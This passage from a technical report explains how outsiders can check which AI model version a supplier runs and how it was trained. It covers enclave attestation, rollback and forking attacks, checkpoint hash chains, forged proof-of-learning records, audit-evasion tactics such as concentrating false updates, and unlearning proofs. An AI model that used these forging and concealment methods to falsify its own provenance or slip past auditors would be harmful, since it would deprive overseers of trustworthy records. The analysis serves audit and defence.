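| Apple returns to an older model | The phone sees an older measurement, which is still in the log | The measurement stays the same |
| An intruder alters weights on the disk | The integrity check should fail | The integrity check should fail |

Even in the first arrangement, the phone needs an expiry date or a list of withdrawn releases to reject an old model. Logging the model's digest separately from the rest of the software would also help, because with a single measurement for everything, an outsider could not tell a new model from a small operating system fix.

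*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that closes this gap. When the server starts, the protected program hashes the base model and its adapter together, and the attestation includes the digest. Another attestation ties that digest to the inputs, the system prompt and the answer. If the hospital's supplier used this design, the hospital could compare the attested digest with the one in the supplier's signed announcement. The program hashes the model only once, at startup, which would take about one and a half to two minutes for a 140-gigabyte model at the speeds measured in the signing experiments.

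### What researchers can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the logged releases, check that the log is consistent, and download the programs in each release. Researchers can also run and modify a release on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The local copy answers requests with demonstration models, so running it does not show which weights Apple's servers use.

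Apple publishes each release within 90 days of logging it, or when a relevant software update becomes available, if that is sooner. Until then, outsiders have a digest but cannot examine the program. Apple has also published source code for some components, but outsiders can't confirm that a program matches it. They would need reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same bytes, and Dittmar and colleagues report that PCC does not have them.

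In their experiments, they overwrote the signature on one of the tokens with zeros, and PCC still answered. Apple's published source code contains a check that should have rejected the token, but the check did not seem to be active on the servers. They also used single-use tokens between two and five times. These faults concern who may use the service, and they did not let anyone in without a valid token. But they are good evidence that Apple's documents and source code do not fully show what its servers do.

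Dittmar and colleagues also checked whether the model changed during their testing, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. Apple had announced a new model in January. The researchers repeated selected requests, got the same results, and concluded that the model had not changed. This is reasonable evidence against a full replacement, but a small update might have left those answers unchanged. When the researchers used the prompting method from Apple's 2024 tests, the model also scored lower on a standard test of general knowledge than Apple had reported. They suggested four explanations, including different settings and a different version of the model. If Apple had published a digest with its score and attested the same digest on its servers, the researchers could have ruled out a different version.

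Husain and Nguyen tested how much can be learned about a program's behaviour from its logged measurement. They built a small imitation of PCC with two image-processing programs and entered both in its log. For 27 photographs, the two programs passed the same checks and returned identical files. One of them also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, from which Husain and Nguyen reconstructed the program's 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly. This result is partly due to the setup, since they approved the secretly recording program themselves. If Apple did this, it would have to publish the program it logged, and a researcher who examined that program might find the hidden function.

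### Meta's and Google's services

Meta offers a similar service, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. According to Meta, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki, the user's app compares the server's measurements with a "third-party ledger", and Meta will publish the server's software image. Apple, by contrast, publishes the PCC log itself. An outside operator makes it harder for Meta to show one user a false log without the operator's help, but users of either log still need witnesses or another way to compare tree heads.

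*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay written a month after Google announced Private AI Compute, compares Google's service with Apple's and Meta's. Neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds. Google had released a summary of an outside audit but no source code. Trail of Bits, which examined Meta's service, rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem because changing a single instruction could add a backdoor. The essay describes Apple's service as the furthest along, partly because researchers have a usable test environment, but none of the three as fully verifiable.

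The same review found that Meta's attestations could be reused indefinitely. If an attacker took apart one server and extracted its key, the attacker could keep presenting that server's old attestation while running different software. Meta has since fixed this. To prevent such reuse, the user's device usually sends a fresh random number that the server must include in its attestation.

### An old saved state is still authentic

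PCC servers avoid one kind of rollback because the Secure Enclave generates new encryption keys for the data volume at every restart, so nobody can restore what the server stored there before. A service that must keep data across restarts, such as a record of the current model version, cannot use this method.

Suppose the supplier's X-ray program runs in an enclave, where the operator of the machine cannot read or alter it. To keep its state across restarts, the program seals the state in a file on an ordinary disk, encrypting and authenticating it with a key that the processor derives specifically for that program. In July, the sealed file contains version 2 of the model. In August, the program installs version 3 and seals a new file. If the operator then restarts the machine and supplies the July file, the program decrypts it without error, because the file is authentic and nothing in it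 shows that a newer one exists. An attestation of the program's code does not reveal the rollback either, because the code is the same in both months.

The operator can also start two copies of the enclave from one sealed file and give each different updates. This is called a forking attack and produces equivocation inside secure hardware. Each copy has genuine attestations and its own consistent history.

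One remedy is a counter that can only go up, stored in a separate security chip. The enclave writes the counter's value into each sealed file and refuses a file whose number does not match the chip's. But the enclave has to update the chip and the file separately, and the machine may crash in between. If the enclave updates the chip first, a crash can leave the chip at 8 and the newest file at 7, and the program can never start again. If it saves the file first, the operator can stop the machine before the counter moves and make the program repeat its work.

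### A hash chain written before the computation

*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a program that trains models on private medical data. The program protects individuals by adding random noise to what it releases, following a standard called differential privacy, and keeps a privacy budget that limits how much it may reveal in total. An operator who restores an older file also restores an unspent budget. The operator could then repeat the same calculation 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, reducing the noise to a tenth.

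An earlier system, ElephantDP, updated its counter after the computation and before releasing the result. Kirschte and colleagues point out that an operator can measure how long a computation takes, stop the enclave before it saves anything, and start again. The result stays secret, but the running time may reveal something about the data. In an extreme test with datasets of three records, they used the running time to detect one particular record, with a detection rate of 29% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The test's privacy guarantee, if it covered only the released model, would have limited the detection rate to about 0.22% at the same false-alarm rate.

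MammothDP therefore updates the chip before it computes. The chip stores a tag h, which starts at zero and summarises every input so far. When new data x_n arrives, the enclave does the following:

1. It opens the sealed file, which contains the model, the remaining budget and the tag h_(n−1).
2. It checks that h_(n−1) equals the tag in the chip.
3. It computes h_n = H(h_(n−1) || x_n) and writes h_n to the chip.
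4. It trains the model and reduces the budget.
5. It seals the new model and budget together with h_n.

If the machine crashes during step 4, the chip contains h_n but the newest file still has h_(n−1). The operator can restart the program with that file and the input x_n. The enclave computes H(h_(n−1) || x_n), checks that it matches the value in the chip, and repeats the interrupted step. If the operator supplies different data, the hash does not match. An older file containing h_(n−2) fails too, because it is infeasible to find an input that hashes with h_(n−2) to give h_n. The tag lets the enclave verify the missing step's input, whereas a counter would show only that one step was missing.

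Repeating the step must not give the operator new information. The enclave therefore derives all its random noise from a seed that is fixed at the first start and includes a contribution from every data owner. A repeated computation then uses the same noise. The program's running time must also depend as little as possible on the data. The supplier could use the same chain for model updates. Once the enclave had written the tag for version 3 to the chip, the July file would no longer work.

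The rollback protection adds only one read, one hash of the input and one write to each update. It needs only a small memory that the enclave can read and write, so it works with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common security chip. Such memories may wear out. If a chip could take 100,000 writes, one update a minute would use them up in 69 days, but monthly model releases would need only 12 writes a year.

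Protecting against timing attacks takes more computation. The hardened program reads every record for every decision tree it trains, even if the tree uses only a sample, and takes about 8 seconds per tree for a million records. It also adds placeholder records to hide the dataset's exact size. For a dataset of 120,000 records, the settings Kirschte and colleagues suggest would add about 10,000 placeholders on average, or roughly 8%.

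### Asking users to check the enclave's state

A chip with a tag protects the hospital only if the enclave is talking to the right chip. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) argue in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that an enclave cannot verify that a TPM is in the same machine. An operator could fork the enclave's history by connecting it to a different TPM in another machine, which is called a cuckoo attack. Intel's older SGX enclaves had a built-in counter, but it is now deprecated.

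Takagi and Hasegawa's alternative relies on the users. They study federated learning, in which many phones train a model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. An enclave combines the updates and adds noise related to that of earlier rounds. If the server could repeat a round with different phones, it could use that relation to remove the earlier noise and recover an individual user's update.

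To prevent this, the server gives the enclave the current state, and the enclave produces a proof about it. A random group of phones checks the proof, and the enclave finishes the round only if they approve. A malicious server may control some phones, but it cannot ensure that it controls every phone in the group. Takagi and Hasegawa give 10⁻⁸ as an example of the chance that a forged proof still passes.

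For example, suppose there are thousands of phones, 10% of them are dishonest, and 15 of 20 phones chosen at random as auditors must approve. The chance that at least 15 of the 20 are dishonest is about one in 100 billion. If 20% of the phones are dishonest, it rises to about one in 5.5 million. These odds assume that the server cannot create unlimited fake phones or choose the auditors. Requiring 15 approvals instead of 20 allows a few honest phones to be offline.

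Takagi and Hasegawa compare their scheme with the main alternatives:

| Method | Is a restored old state rejected? | Can the service recover from a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the state only inside the enclave | Yes | No, the state is lost |
| Seal the state on disk | No | Yes |
| Copy the state between several enclaves, without sealing | Yes | Only if most of them keep running |
| Copy the state between several enclaves, with sealing | Only if an attacker controls no more than a minority | Yes |
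| Add an outside security chip | Yes, if the enclave is talking to the right chip | Yes |
| Ask randomly chosen users | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |

In the experiments, auditing added little work per phone, and this did not grow with the number of phones. The method suits services with many users. A supplier with a dozen hospitals could not get such good odds of detection, and would do better with an outside chip or independent witnesses for its log.

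### Chip makers' keys and physical access

An attestation is trustworthy only if the key that signed it is secret. Someone who extracts the key from a genuine chip can run any model on any computer and attest that it is the approved one. The chip's maker could do the same by certifying a key that doesn't belong to a genuine chip. Users also have to trust that the maker designed the enclave correctly.

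The essay on private AI clouds reports that in 2025 researchers broke the protections of Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA Confidential Computing by connecting less than $1,000 of equipment to the hardware. Chip makers often exclude physical attacks like these from the threats they claim to protect against. Other attacks need no physical access and exploit faults in how processors run programs, or differences in running time like those Kirschte and colleagues measured.

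Apple tries to make physical attacks difficult and easy to notice. It photographs each server's components at high resolution, seals the case with a tamper switch, and lets an outside observer monitor the checks at the data centre. Apple (2026) published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's statements about its controls over preparing PCC servers for service between May 2025 and April 2026. Apple also sends requests to randomly chosen servers, which limits what an attacker gains from opening one.

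In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that for any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. An attacker with one vendor's key would still need another vendor's. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google, say that the new platform meets Apple's security and transparency goals, but Apple said at launch that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Husain and Nguyen add that users now have to trust more companies, firmware and supply chains.

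The arrangement does make it harder for Apple to run a secret model by tampering with the hardware. Apple decides which software the machines may run, but Google has physical access to them, so Apple would need Google's help or a way past Google's guards. A supplier that runs the X-ray program in its own building can open the server itself, so its attestations are weaker evidence that the supplier hasn't tampered with the server than that an outsider hasn't. The hospital could ask the supplier to rent attested machines from a cloud company instead.

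## Commitments made during training

When the X-ray supplier publishes a digest of version 3 on release day, the hospital can recognise those exact weights later, but it can't tell how the supplier produced them. This matters if the supplier trained the model on the same two thousand images that the hospital uses for testing, because a good test result then means very little. A supplier can make its account of the training harder to fake by publishing commitments while training is under way.

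### A chain over checkpoints and batches

Training feeds a model one batch of data at a time and adjusts the weights after each. Every so often the supplier saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, defines a "Merkle weight chain" for models that keep learning after release, and it works just as well for ordinary training:

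h_0 = H(W_0)

h_t = H(W_t || h_(t−1) || H(B_t))

Here W_t is the checkpoint at stage t and B_t is the data used to reach it. Despite the name, this is a chain, not a tree. Altering W_1 changes h_1, which is part of the input to h_2, so h_2 and every later value change too.

Suppose the supplier trains in four stages, and the second batch contains the hospital's test images. After training, the supplier decides to hide this. It replaces B_2 with a harmless batch B_2* and recomputes the chain:

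| Stage | Chain from training | Chain recomputed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h_1, from W_1, h_0 and B_1 | h_1 |
| 2 | h_2, from W_2, h_1 and B_2 | h_2*, from W_2, h_1 and B_2* |
| 3 | h_3, from W_3, h_2 and B_3 | h_3*, from W_3, h_2* and B_3 |
| 4 | h_4, from W_4, h_3 and B_4 | h_4*, from W_4, h_3* and B_4 |

The forgery requires computing three hashes. With checkpoints of 14 gigabytes each, this takes 25 to 35 seconds at the speeds measured in the signing experiments.

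If the supplier publishes nothing until release, it can announce h_4* and hand over the false history, and every link will verify. But if it published h_2 in February, when the second stage ended, the hospital can recompute the second value from the false history, get h_2*, and see that it doesn't match h_2. The supplier can't change the first batch or the first checkpoint either, because h_2 depends on both. It can still rewrite stages 3 and 4, which came after the published value. And if it was already hiding the test images in February, it could have put B_2* into the chain from the start. The supplier should publish and timestamp each value as soon as it computes it, to leave little time for rewriting.

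Nagaraj claims that a validator "need only verify the chain tip" to certify the whole history, but the proof assumes that the validator already holds the true last value. That value protects the history only against changes made after the validator received it. A hospital that received h_4 when training ended can detect any later change, but one that was first given h_4* will certify the false history.

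Because the formula hashes the weights directly, the hospital needs complete copies of W_2, W_3 and W_4 to check W_1 against h_4. If the supplier used H(W_t) in place of W_t, the hospital would need only two digests, or 64 bytes, for each later stage.

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, also start from the problem that a developer can edit or regenerate logs after training. Their system records what happens to each sample, including whether it was used for training or testing, and periodically puts a Merkle root of the records on a blockchain. A patient with permission to query the system could find out when the supplier used her scan and check that the record has not changed since. However, the system replaces each person's identifier with a plain digest, which anyone who obtains the records can reverse by guessing patient numbers.

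### A valid chain can join unrelated models

The chain accepts any bytes as the next checkpoint, so the supplier could download someone else's model, enter it as W_4, and get a valid link. Checking whether W_4 came from W_3 requires rerunning that stage of training.

To recompute the next checkpoint, a verifier needs the weights, the data, the training program, its settings, its random seeds and the optimizer's state. In most training programs, this state includes a memory of earlier corrections. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and the current batch calls for a correction of 2. One simple optimizer adds 90% of its memory to the correction and subtracts a tenth of the total from the weight. If its memory is 0, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.30. If its memory is 1, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.21. A record that leaves out the optimizer's state therefore does not determine the next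 checkpoint.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a scheme of this kind to show that someone had done the work of training a model. The trainer gives the verifier the dataset, the weights at regular intervals, and a list of the data points used in each interval. The verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals. To allow for rounding differences, it accepts a recorded checkpoint if the distance from its own result is below a threshold.

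Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported ways to forge such records with little computation. Forgers could exploit the threshold. Suppose it is 0.1 and a stolen model is at a distance of 5 from some random starting weights. The forger places 49 false checkpoints at equal distances along the line between them, so that each step is 0.1 long, and declares training data that barely moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a step, the result is always within the permitted distance of the next checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes another forgery, in which the forger trains honestly for a few steps and then constructs data that makes the model jump to the stolen weights in a single step.

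These attacks also undermine claims about training data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if two records with different data end at the same weights, an outsider cannot tell which data the trainer used.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, a statistical check that needs much less repetition. For a while after seeing a text in training, a language model fits it unusually well, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data declared at that point. However, Liu and Sharma object in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that the effect would still appear if the trainer had mixed in undeclared data. In their tests, the check could not reliably detect added sequences.

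### The record in Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's own system records every single update. (Their "witness" is the resulting record, and has nothing to do with the parties that countersign tree heads.) A recording program runs next to the training program on the trainer's machines. It first enters a random number for the run, digests of the starting weights and optimizer state, and a digest of the training program. Then, for each update, it does the following:

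1. It commits to the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update.
2. It commits to the weights and optimizer state after the update.
3. It derives a random number from these commitments and the previous entry, which decides whether to replay the update. In the experiments, it replayed 1% of updates.
4. If the update is selected, it runs the committed training program again from the same starting point and compares the results.
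5. If the trainer wants to release a checkpoint, it adds a digest of the full weights and the values of a few randomly chosen weights.

Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature from a key that the program uses only once. The trainer can't do honest work only on the updates that will be replayed, because the choice of updates depends on commitments it has already made. The outside verifier checks the signatures, the random choices, the replay results, and whether each update starts from the state where the previous one ended. It can do this without training anything.

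To commit to the weights quickly enough at every update, the program hashes a sketch, a smaller set of numbers computed from the weights. It computes the sketch by multiplying each row of weights by a few fixed vectors. For example, the row (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) and the vector (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) give 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. If a cheat raises the first weight to 0.6, the sketch becomes 1.1. To bring it back to 0.9, the cheat has to change another weight, such as by lowering the second to 0.3. Liu and Sharma prove that with l random vectors, any change to a row that leaves its sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 of the row's weights.

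The program hashes the optimizer state in several rounds, using fresh secret numbers in each. Two different states match in any one round with probability at most one half, so the chance that they match in all of 20 rounds is below one in a million.

### Searching the record for a passage

The commitment to the data has two parts. One is an ordinary hash of the batch. The other lets a verifier search for a particular passage. It gives a value to every run of L consecutive tokens d_1 to d_L:

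d_1 a^(L−1) + d_2 a^(L−2) + ... + d_L, modulo a large prime p

As a toy example, let L = 3, a = 10 and p = 97, and let the training text be the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1. The first three tokens give 314, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 97. The last three give 141, which leaves 44. To check whether the supplier trained its report-writing model on the passage 1, 4, 1, a hospital computes 44 and finds it in the record. If the value were missing, the passage would not be in the recorded data. Neither a paraphrase nor a copy with one token changed in every run of three would match.

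These values can reveal the training text, although Liu and Sharma describe the record as privacy-preserving. Multiplying one value by a and subtracting the result from the next value leaves a number that depends only on the token that left the run and the token that entered it. (In the example, 44 − 10 × 23 = −186, which has the same remainder as 1 − 1,000 × 3.) The models in the experiments had a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, so there are about ten billion possible pairs. If p is much larger than that, the number will normally identify the pair. Anyone who knows a and p and can read the values in order could therefore reconstruct the text. A supplier with confidential reports should show these values only to a verifier it trusts.

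### How much random replay guarantees

The calculation is the same as for random audits of answers. If the program replays 1% of all updates and a replay always exposes a false one, the chance that k false updates all escape is 0.99^k:

| False updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A trainer can exploit this by concentrating the cheating in a few updates. It will probably be caught if it adds 300 undeclared sequences one per update, but probably not if it puts 60 in each of five updates, although concentrating them may affect the model differently. It could even train honestly on the declared data and then swap in the weights of a different model in a single update, much like the jump that defeated proof-of-learning. The record would expose the swap only if the program replayed that update, which has a 1% chance. The program can optionally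 record the model's output scores at each update, which might reveal such a sudden change. Recording the size of each update would also help, because the trainer would then have to spread the swap over many false updates, which random replay is good at catching.

A trainer could hide false updates by repeating the whole training until no replay hits one. The number of attempts needed depends on how many updates are false. With 300 false updates it would take about 20 attempts on average, and with one the first attempt would nearly always succeed. Liu and Sharma argue that this approach is impractical because it would take about 100 attempts, but that figure does not hold in general. Their protocol also has the verifier register each run in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure. This rule protects better than the number of attempts does, provided the trainer cannot register again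 under another name.

The soundness theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that cheating escapes. For tampering with the weights alone, the limit for one update is

1 − p_check × G/N

ignoring the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. Here p_check is the replay rate, N is the number of weights, and G is the smallest number of weights that a change can alter without showing up in the sketch. The fraction G/N appears because a replay compares the two sketches but only one randomly chosen weight.

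In a large model, this limit can be very weak. If the sketch used 21 vectors, the guaranteed chance of detecting a hidden change to 22 of 2.02 billion weights would be about one in nine billion. Undeclared data is easier to catch because it normally changes the optimizer state too, and a replay compares that state in full. The limit for such an update is 0.99, as in the table. Evidence on detecting tampering aimed at the weights alone comes mainly from experiments.

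In those experiments, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences at various rates, spread evenly over the run. With 1% of updates replayed, the system caught the cheating almost every time at the rates earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. They also tried to alter a finished model with 100 million weights so that it responded differently to chosen sequences of 64 tokens, without changing its sketch. The sketch still detected every altered version they plotted. These results provide little evidence on whether the system would catch a trainer who cheats in only a few updates.

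On two H100 graphics processors, the system increased the training time of a model with 2.02 billion weights by up to 19% and its memory use by up to 11%. It did not affect the trained model. The verifier can read the record as a stream, without storing all of it. This overhead is acceptable for a university laboratory, but the largest models train on thousands of processors, and the experiments do not show how the system would perform at that scale.

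### A recorder on the trainer's own machine

All of this relies on a recording program that runs on hardware the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma hide the program's keys in deliberately obscure code and assume that the trainer cannot extract them or change how the program behaves. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign any record. They asked an AI programming agent, Kimi K3, to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional audit and do not claim that the protection is complete. They also describe an alternative, proving cryptographically that the recording program ran correctly, which would be slower.

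The trainer could also hide data in the training program or the starting weights. The system guards against data hidden in the program by measuring its compiled size, since a large dataset would make it conspicuously big. The verifier must also have the starting weights, but inspecting them may not reveal what an earlier training run put there. A supplier can remove this doubt by generating the starting weights from a public random number, but only if it trains from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing model.

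### Linking data, training and release in Atlas

Version 3 also depends on what the supplier did before and after training, such as cleaning the images and packaging the release. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, connect these stages by having each signed record include the digest of the previous one. In simplified form, the X-ray model would have three:

```
A1 = Sign(raw images, clean images, cleaning program)
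A2 = Sign(clean images, weights, training program, H(A1))
A3 = Sign(weights, release files, packaging program, H(A2))
```

Each item in the brackets stands for a digest. The hospital hashes the release files, finds A3 in a transparency log, and follows the digests back to the raw images. If the cloud company had trained the model on a different set of clean images, the inputs of A2 would not match the outputs of A1.

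Unlike a checkpoint chain, Atlas also gives the hospital a reason to believe that the training happened as recorded. The programs run in secure hardware, which signs each record along with a measurement of the software. But Spoczynski and colleagues assume that this hardware works, exclude physical attacks on it, and trust the operator of the log. Their prototype used a protected environment on Intel processors, and they note that support for attesting graphics processors was still a problem. They tested it by fine-tuning two language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, the prototype increased training time by less than 8%.

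Atlas cannot verify that the raw images were sound when the first program hashed them. A supplier could also omit a stage or describe it wrongly, so the hospital needs to know in advance which records to expect. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a list of records for the training stage. The list includes digests of the data and code, the software environment, the training settings and random seeds, the type of processor, and the training log. A company's systems would automatically admit, quarantine or block a model based on this evidence. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the idea.

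### Proving that an image was or was not in the data

A supplier may want to answer questions about individual images while keeping the rest of its data secret. It can prove that an image is present by placing all the images in a Merkle tree and giving an inclusion proof. Proving that an image is absent is harder, because in a tree arranged by date it could have been anywhere.

One remedy is to let each image's digest determine its position in a tree. Suppose the tree has eight positions, numbered 000 to 111, and the supplier's images are at 010 and 110. An image whose digest leads to 011 could be stored only there, so the supplier can prove its absence by showing that 011 is empty. In an ordinary tree, the proof would also reveal something about the neighbouring positions. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) explains how a zero-knowledge set avoids this with special commitments, which the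 prover can open to show that a path leads to an empty position. *zkSBOM* (2026), which uses zero-knowledge sets for lists of software components, notes that the proofs also hide how many items the set contains.

The supplier could commit to its training images in the same way. The hospital could then learn whether a particular scan was in the committed set without learning anything about other people's scans. Both sides have to use exactly the same encoding. If the supplier had cropped the scan or saved it in another format, a proof that the original file was absent would be valid but misleading.

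More seriously, the supplier may have trained on images it did not commit to. Let S be the set of images it committed to and S′ the set it trained on. The proof shows that a scan x is not in S, but the hospital wants to know whether x is in S′. A dishonest supplier can leave x out of the commitment, train on S and x together, and still give a valid proof that x is not in S.

To close the gap, the supplier has to prove that the weights came from training on the committed data. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof, called a zero-knowledge proof of training, for a common type of model based on decision trees. The prover must show that it knows a dataset that matches the commitment and produces the committed model under the agreed training procedure. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that first proves this link and then lets auditors ask further questions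 about the committed data and weights. Such proofs are slow for neural networks. Liu and Sharma cite one system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. At one second each, 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours, and a model with seven billion weights is 700 times as large.

### Restoring a model from before a deletion

If a patient asks the supplier to delete her scans, the supplier has to delete the files and also remove their influence from the trained model, because a model can memorise parts of its data. Removing that influence is called unlearning. The patient can't confirm it by examining the weights, because training with or without a particular scan can sometimes produce the same weights.

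*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) therefore has the supplier prove that it followed an agreed procedure. After each change, the supplier publishes four hashes, which commit it to the training state, the model, the remaining training records and the deleted records. The last hash comes from a chain that the supplier can only add to. The supplier then proves that it updated the model correctly and that none of the remaining training records is also on the list of deleted records. To show the patient that her scan is gone, it proves that the scan is on the deleted list. It cannot secretly use the scan again in a later version, because the proof for that version would fail.

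Eisenhofer and colleagues tested three ways of unlearning on a simple linear model, trained on 100 records with ten numbers each:

| Task | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 100 records | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Delete 10 records by retraining without them | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Delete 10 records by subtracting the updates they caused | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Delete 10 records by training in reverse on them | 53 s | 20 s |

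Generating a proof for even a neural network with only four hidden units took over 24 minutes, so the method was far from practical for an X-ray model. The two faster kinds of unlearning are also approximate. For example, subtracting a scan's own updates leaves its indirect influence on every later update. A valid proof shows that the supplier followed the procedure, which may still leave some of the scan's influence in the model.

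Suppose the supplier deletes the patient's scans in June and proves it. In August an update goes wrong, and an engineer restores the May model from a backup. The patient's data influences diagnoses again, and someone who probes the model may be able to extract parts of that data. The June proofs all remain valid, because they are about the June model. Eisenhofer and colleagues state that a supplier must also use its newest model to answer requests, but leave proving this to other methods.

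The list of deleted records can help here. The May commitment contains an older version of the list, without the patient's scan. If the supplier has to use a proof of inference or secure hardware to tie each answer to a commitment, the patient can ask for proof that the list in that commitment includes her scan. The supplier cannot provide this proof if the answer came from the May model.

The supplier could also add the scan again under a new identifier, and the system would treat it as a different record. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not try to prevent this. They suggest logging every added record and comparing new ones with old ones, but an identical scan might come from another hospital that is entitled to submit it.

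Deletion also conflicts with keeping a checkable training history. To replay a stage of a checkpoint chain, the supplier needs the old weights and the original batch, which the patient wants it to destroy. The supplier can delete the weights and the batch but keep their digests, so the published chain stays intact. But nobody can then replay the affected stages, so any audit of them has to happen before the deletion.

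## Laws and standards that identify model versions

A publisher that wants to hide its changes is unlikely to adopt any of these methods voluntarily. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers of large, general-purpose AI models to document or report new versions, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. None of these laws requires a public digest, though the EU comes closest, with a form that mentions a secure hash.

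### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories must document everything listed in its Model Documentation Form, whether or not they use the form itself. Adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its legal duties.

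Under "Model authenticity", providers enter "evidence that establishes the provenance and authenticity of the model", such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed", or the web address of the service if the provider hosts the model. The item ends with "where available", so a provider without such evidence can apparently leave it blank. The form does not specify a hash function or which files to hash, so a provider could give the digest of the weights and leave out the tokenizer.

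A hosted model's web address identifies the service but not the model version it is running, so all three models that DeepSeek served as "deepseek-v4-flash" could have had the same entry.

The form marks who should receive each item:

| Item | EU's AI Office and national authorities | Companies that build on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and the public versions covered | On request | Yes | Only if the provider chooses |
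| Names and versions of any base models | On request | Yes | Only if the provider chooses |
| Secure hash or web address | On request | No | Only if the provider chooses |

A company that downloads a model could hash it, but it doesn't receive the official digest to compare. The AI Office can request the digest, but the form does not give it a copy of the weights. If the X-ray supplier builds its report writer on another company's language model, it can ask that provider only for additional information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The provider should normally answer within 14 days, but it could argue that a digest is not necessary for either purpose. The hospital is not on the list of recipients.

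The Act also exempts most models released under free and open-source licences from the documentation duties, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. Anyone can download and hash the exempt models' weights, so the exemption covers many of the cases in which a digest would be most useful.

Signatories must update the documentation to reflect relevant changes, including new versions of the same model, and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Whether a change counts as relevant may depend on how the provider filled in the authenticity item. If a provider retrains a language model slightly, its architecture, size and intended uses probably stay the same. A digest entered for the authenticity item would immediately be wrong, but a web address would still be correct.

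The provider keeps the ten-year archive. The code calls for protection against "unintended alterations", which does not cover a provider deliberately rewriting its own old forms. A timestamp on each version of the form would make such rewriting detectable. The code encourages signatories to follow established technical standards for their records, but does not require timestamps.

### Substantially modified models in California and New York

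California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the state's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The amendment added a duty to publish a report on each new model. This duty mirrors California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

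Both laws apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* and New York's *S. 8828* require the same contents: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played. Neither law's list includes a version number or a digest.

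| | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Placing a model on the market, or a relevant change to the documented information | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| What the provider must publish | Contact details for requesting the documentation | A report on the model, with risk summaries from large developers |
| What identifies the version | Names of versions, and a hash or web address where available | The release date |
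| Could an outsider detect an unreported change? | Seldom, because the documentation is confidential | Only by showing that the model changed and that the change was substantial |

Neither state defines "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a change is big enough to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report such changes but don't have to publish how they decide.

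Suppose a developer's framework requires it to report substantial updates, defined as those that raise the score on a test of dangerous capabilities by at least five points. Three successive updates of four points each would raise the score by 12. The developer would not have to report any of them if it compared each version only with the one before, but it would have to report the second if it compared each version with the last one it reported. The developer should therefore specify in the framework which comparison applies, and an auditor would need to be able to identify every intermediate version to check that the developer followed it.

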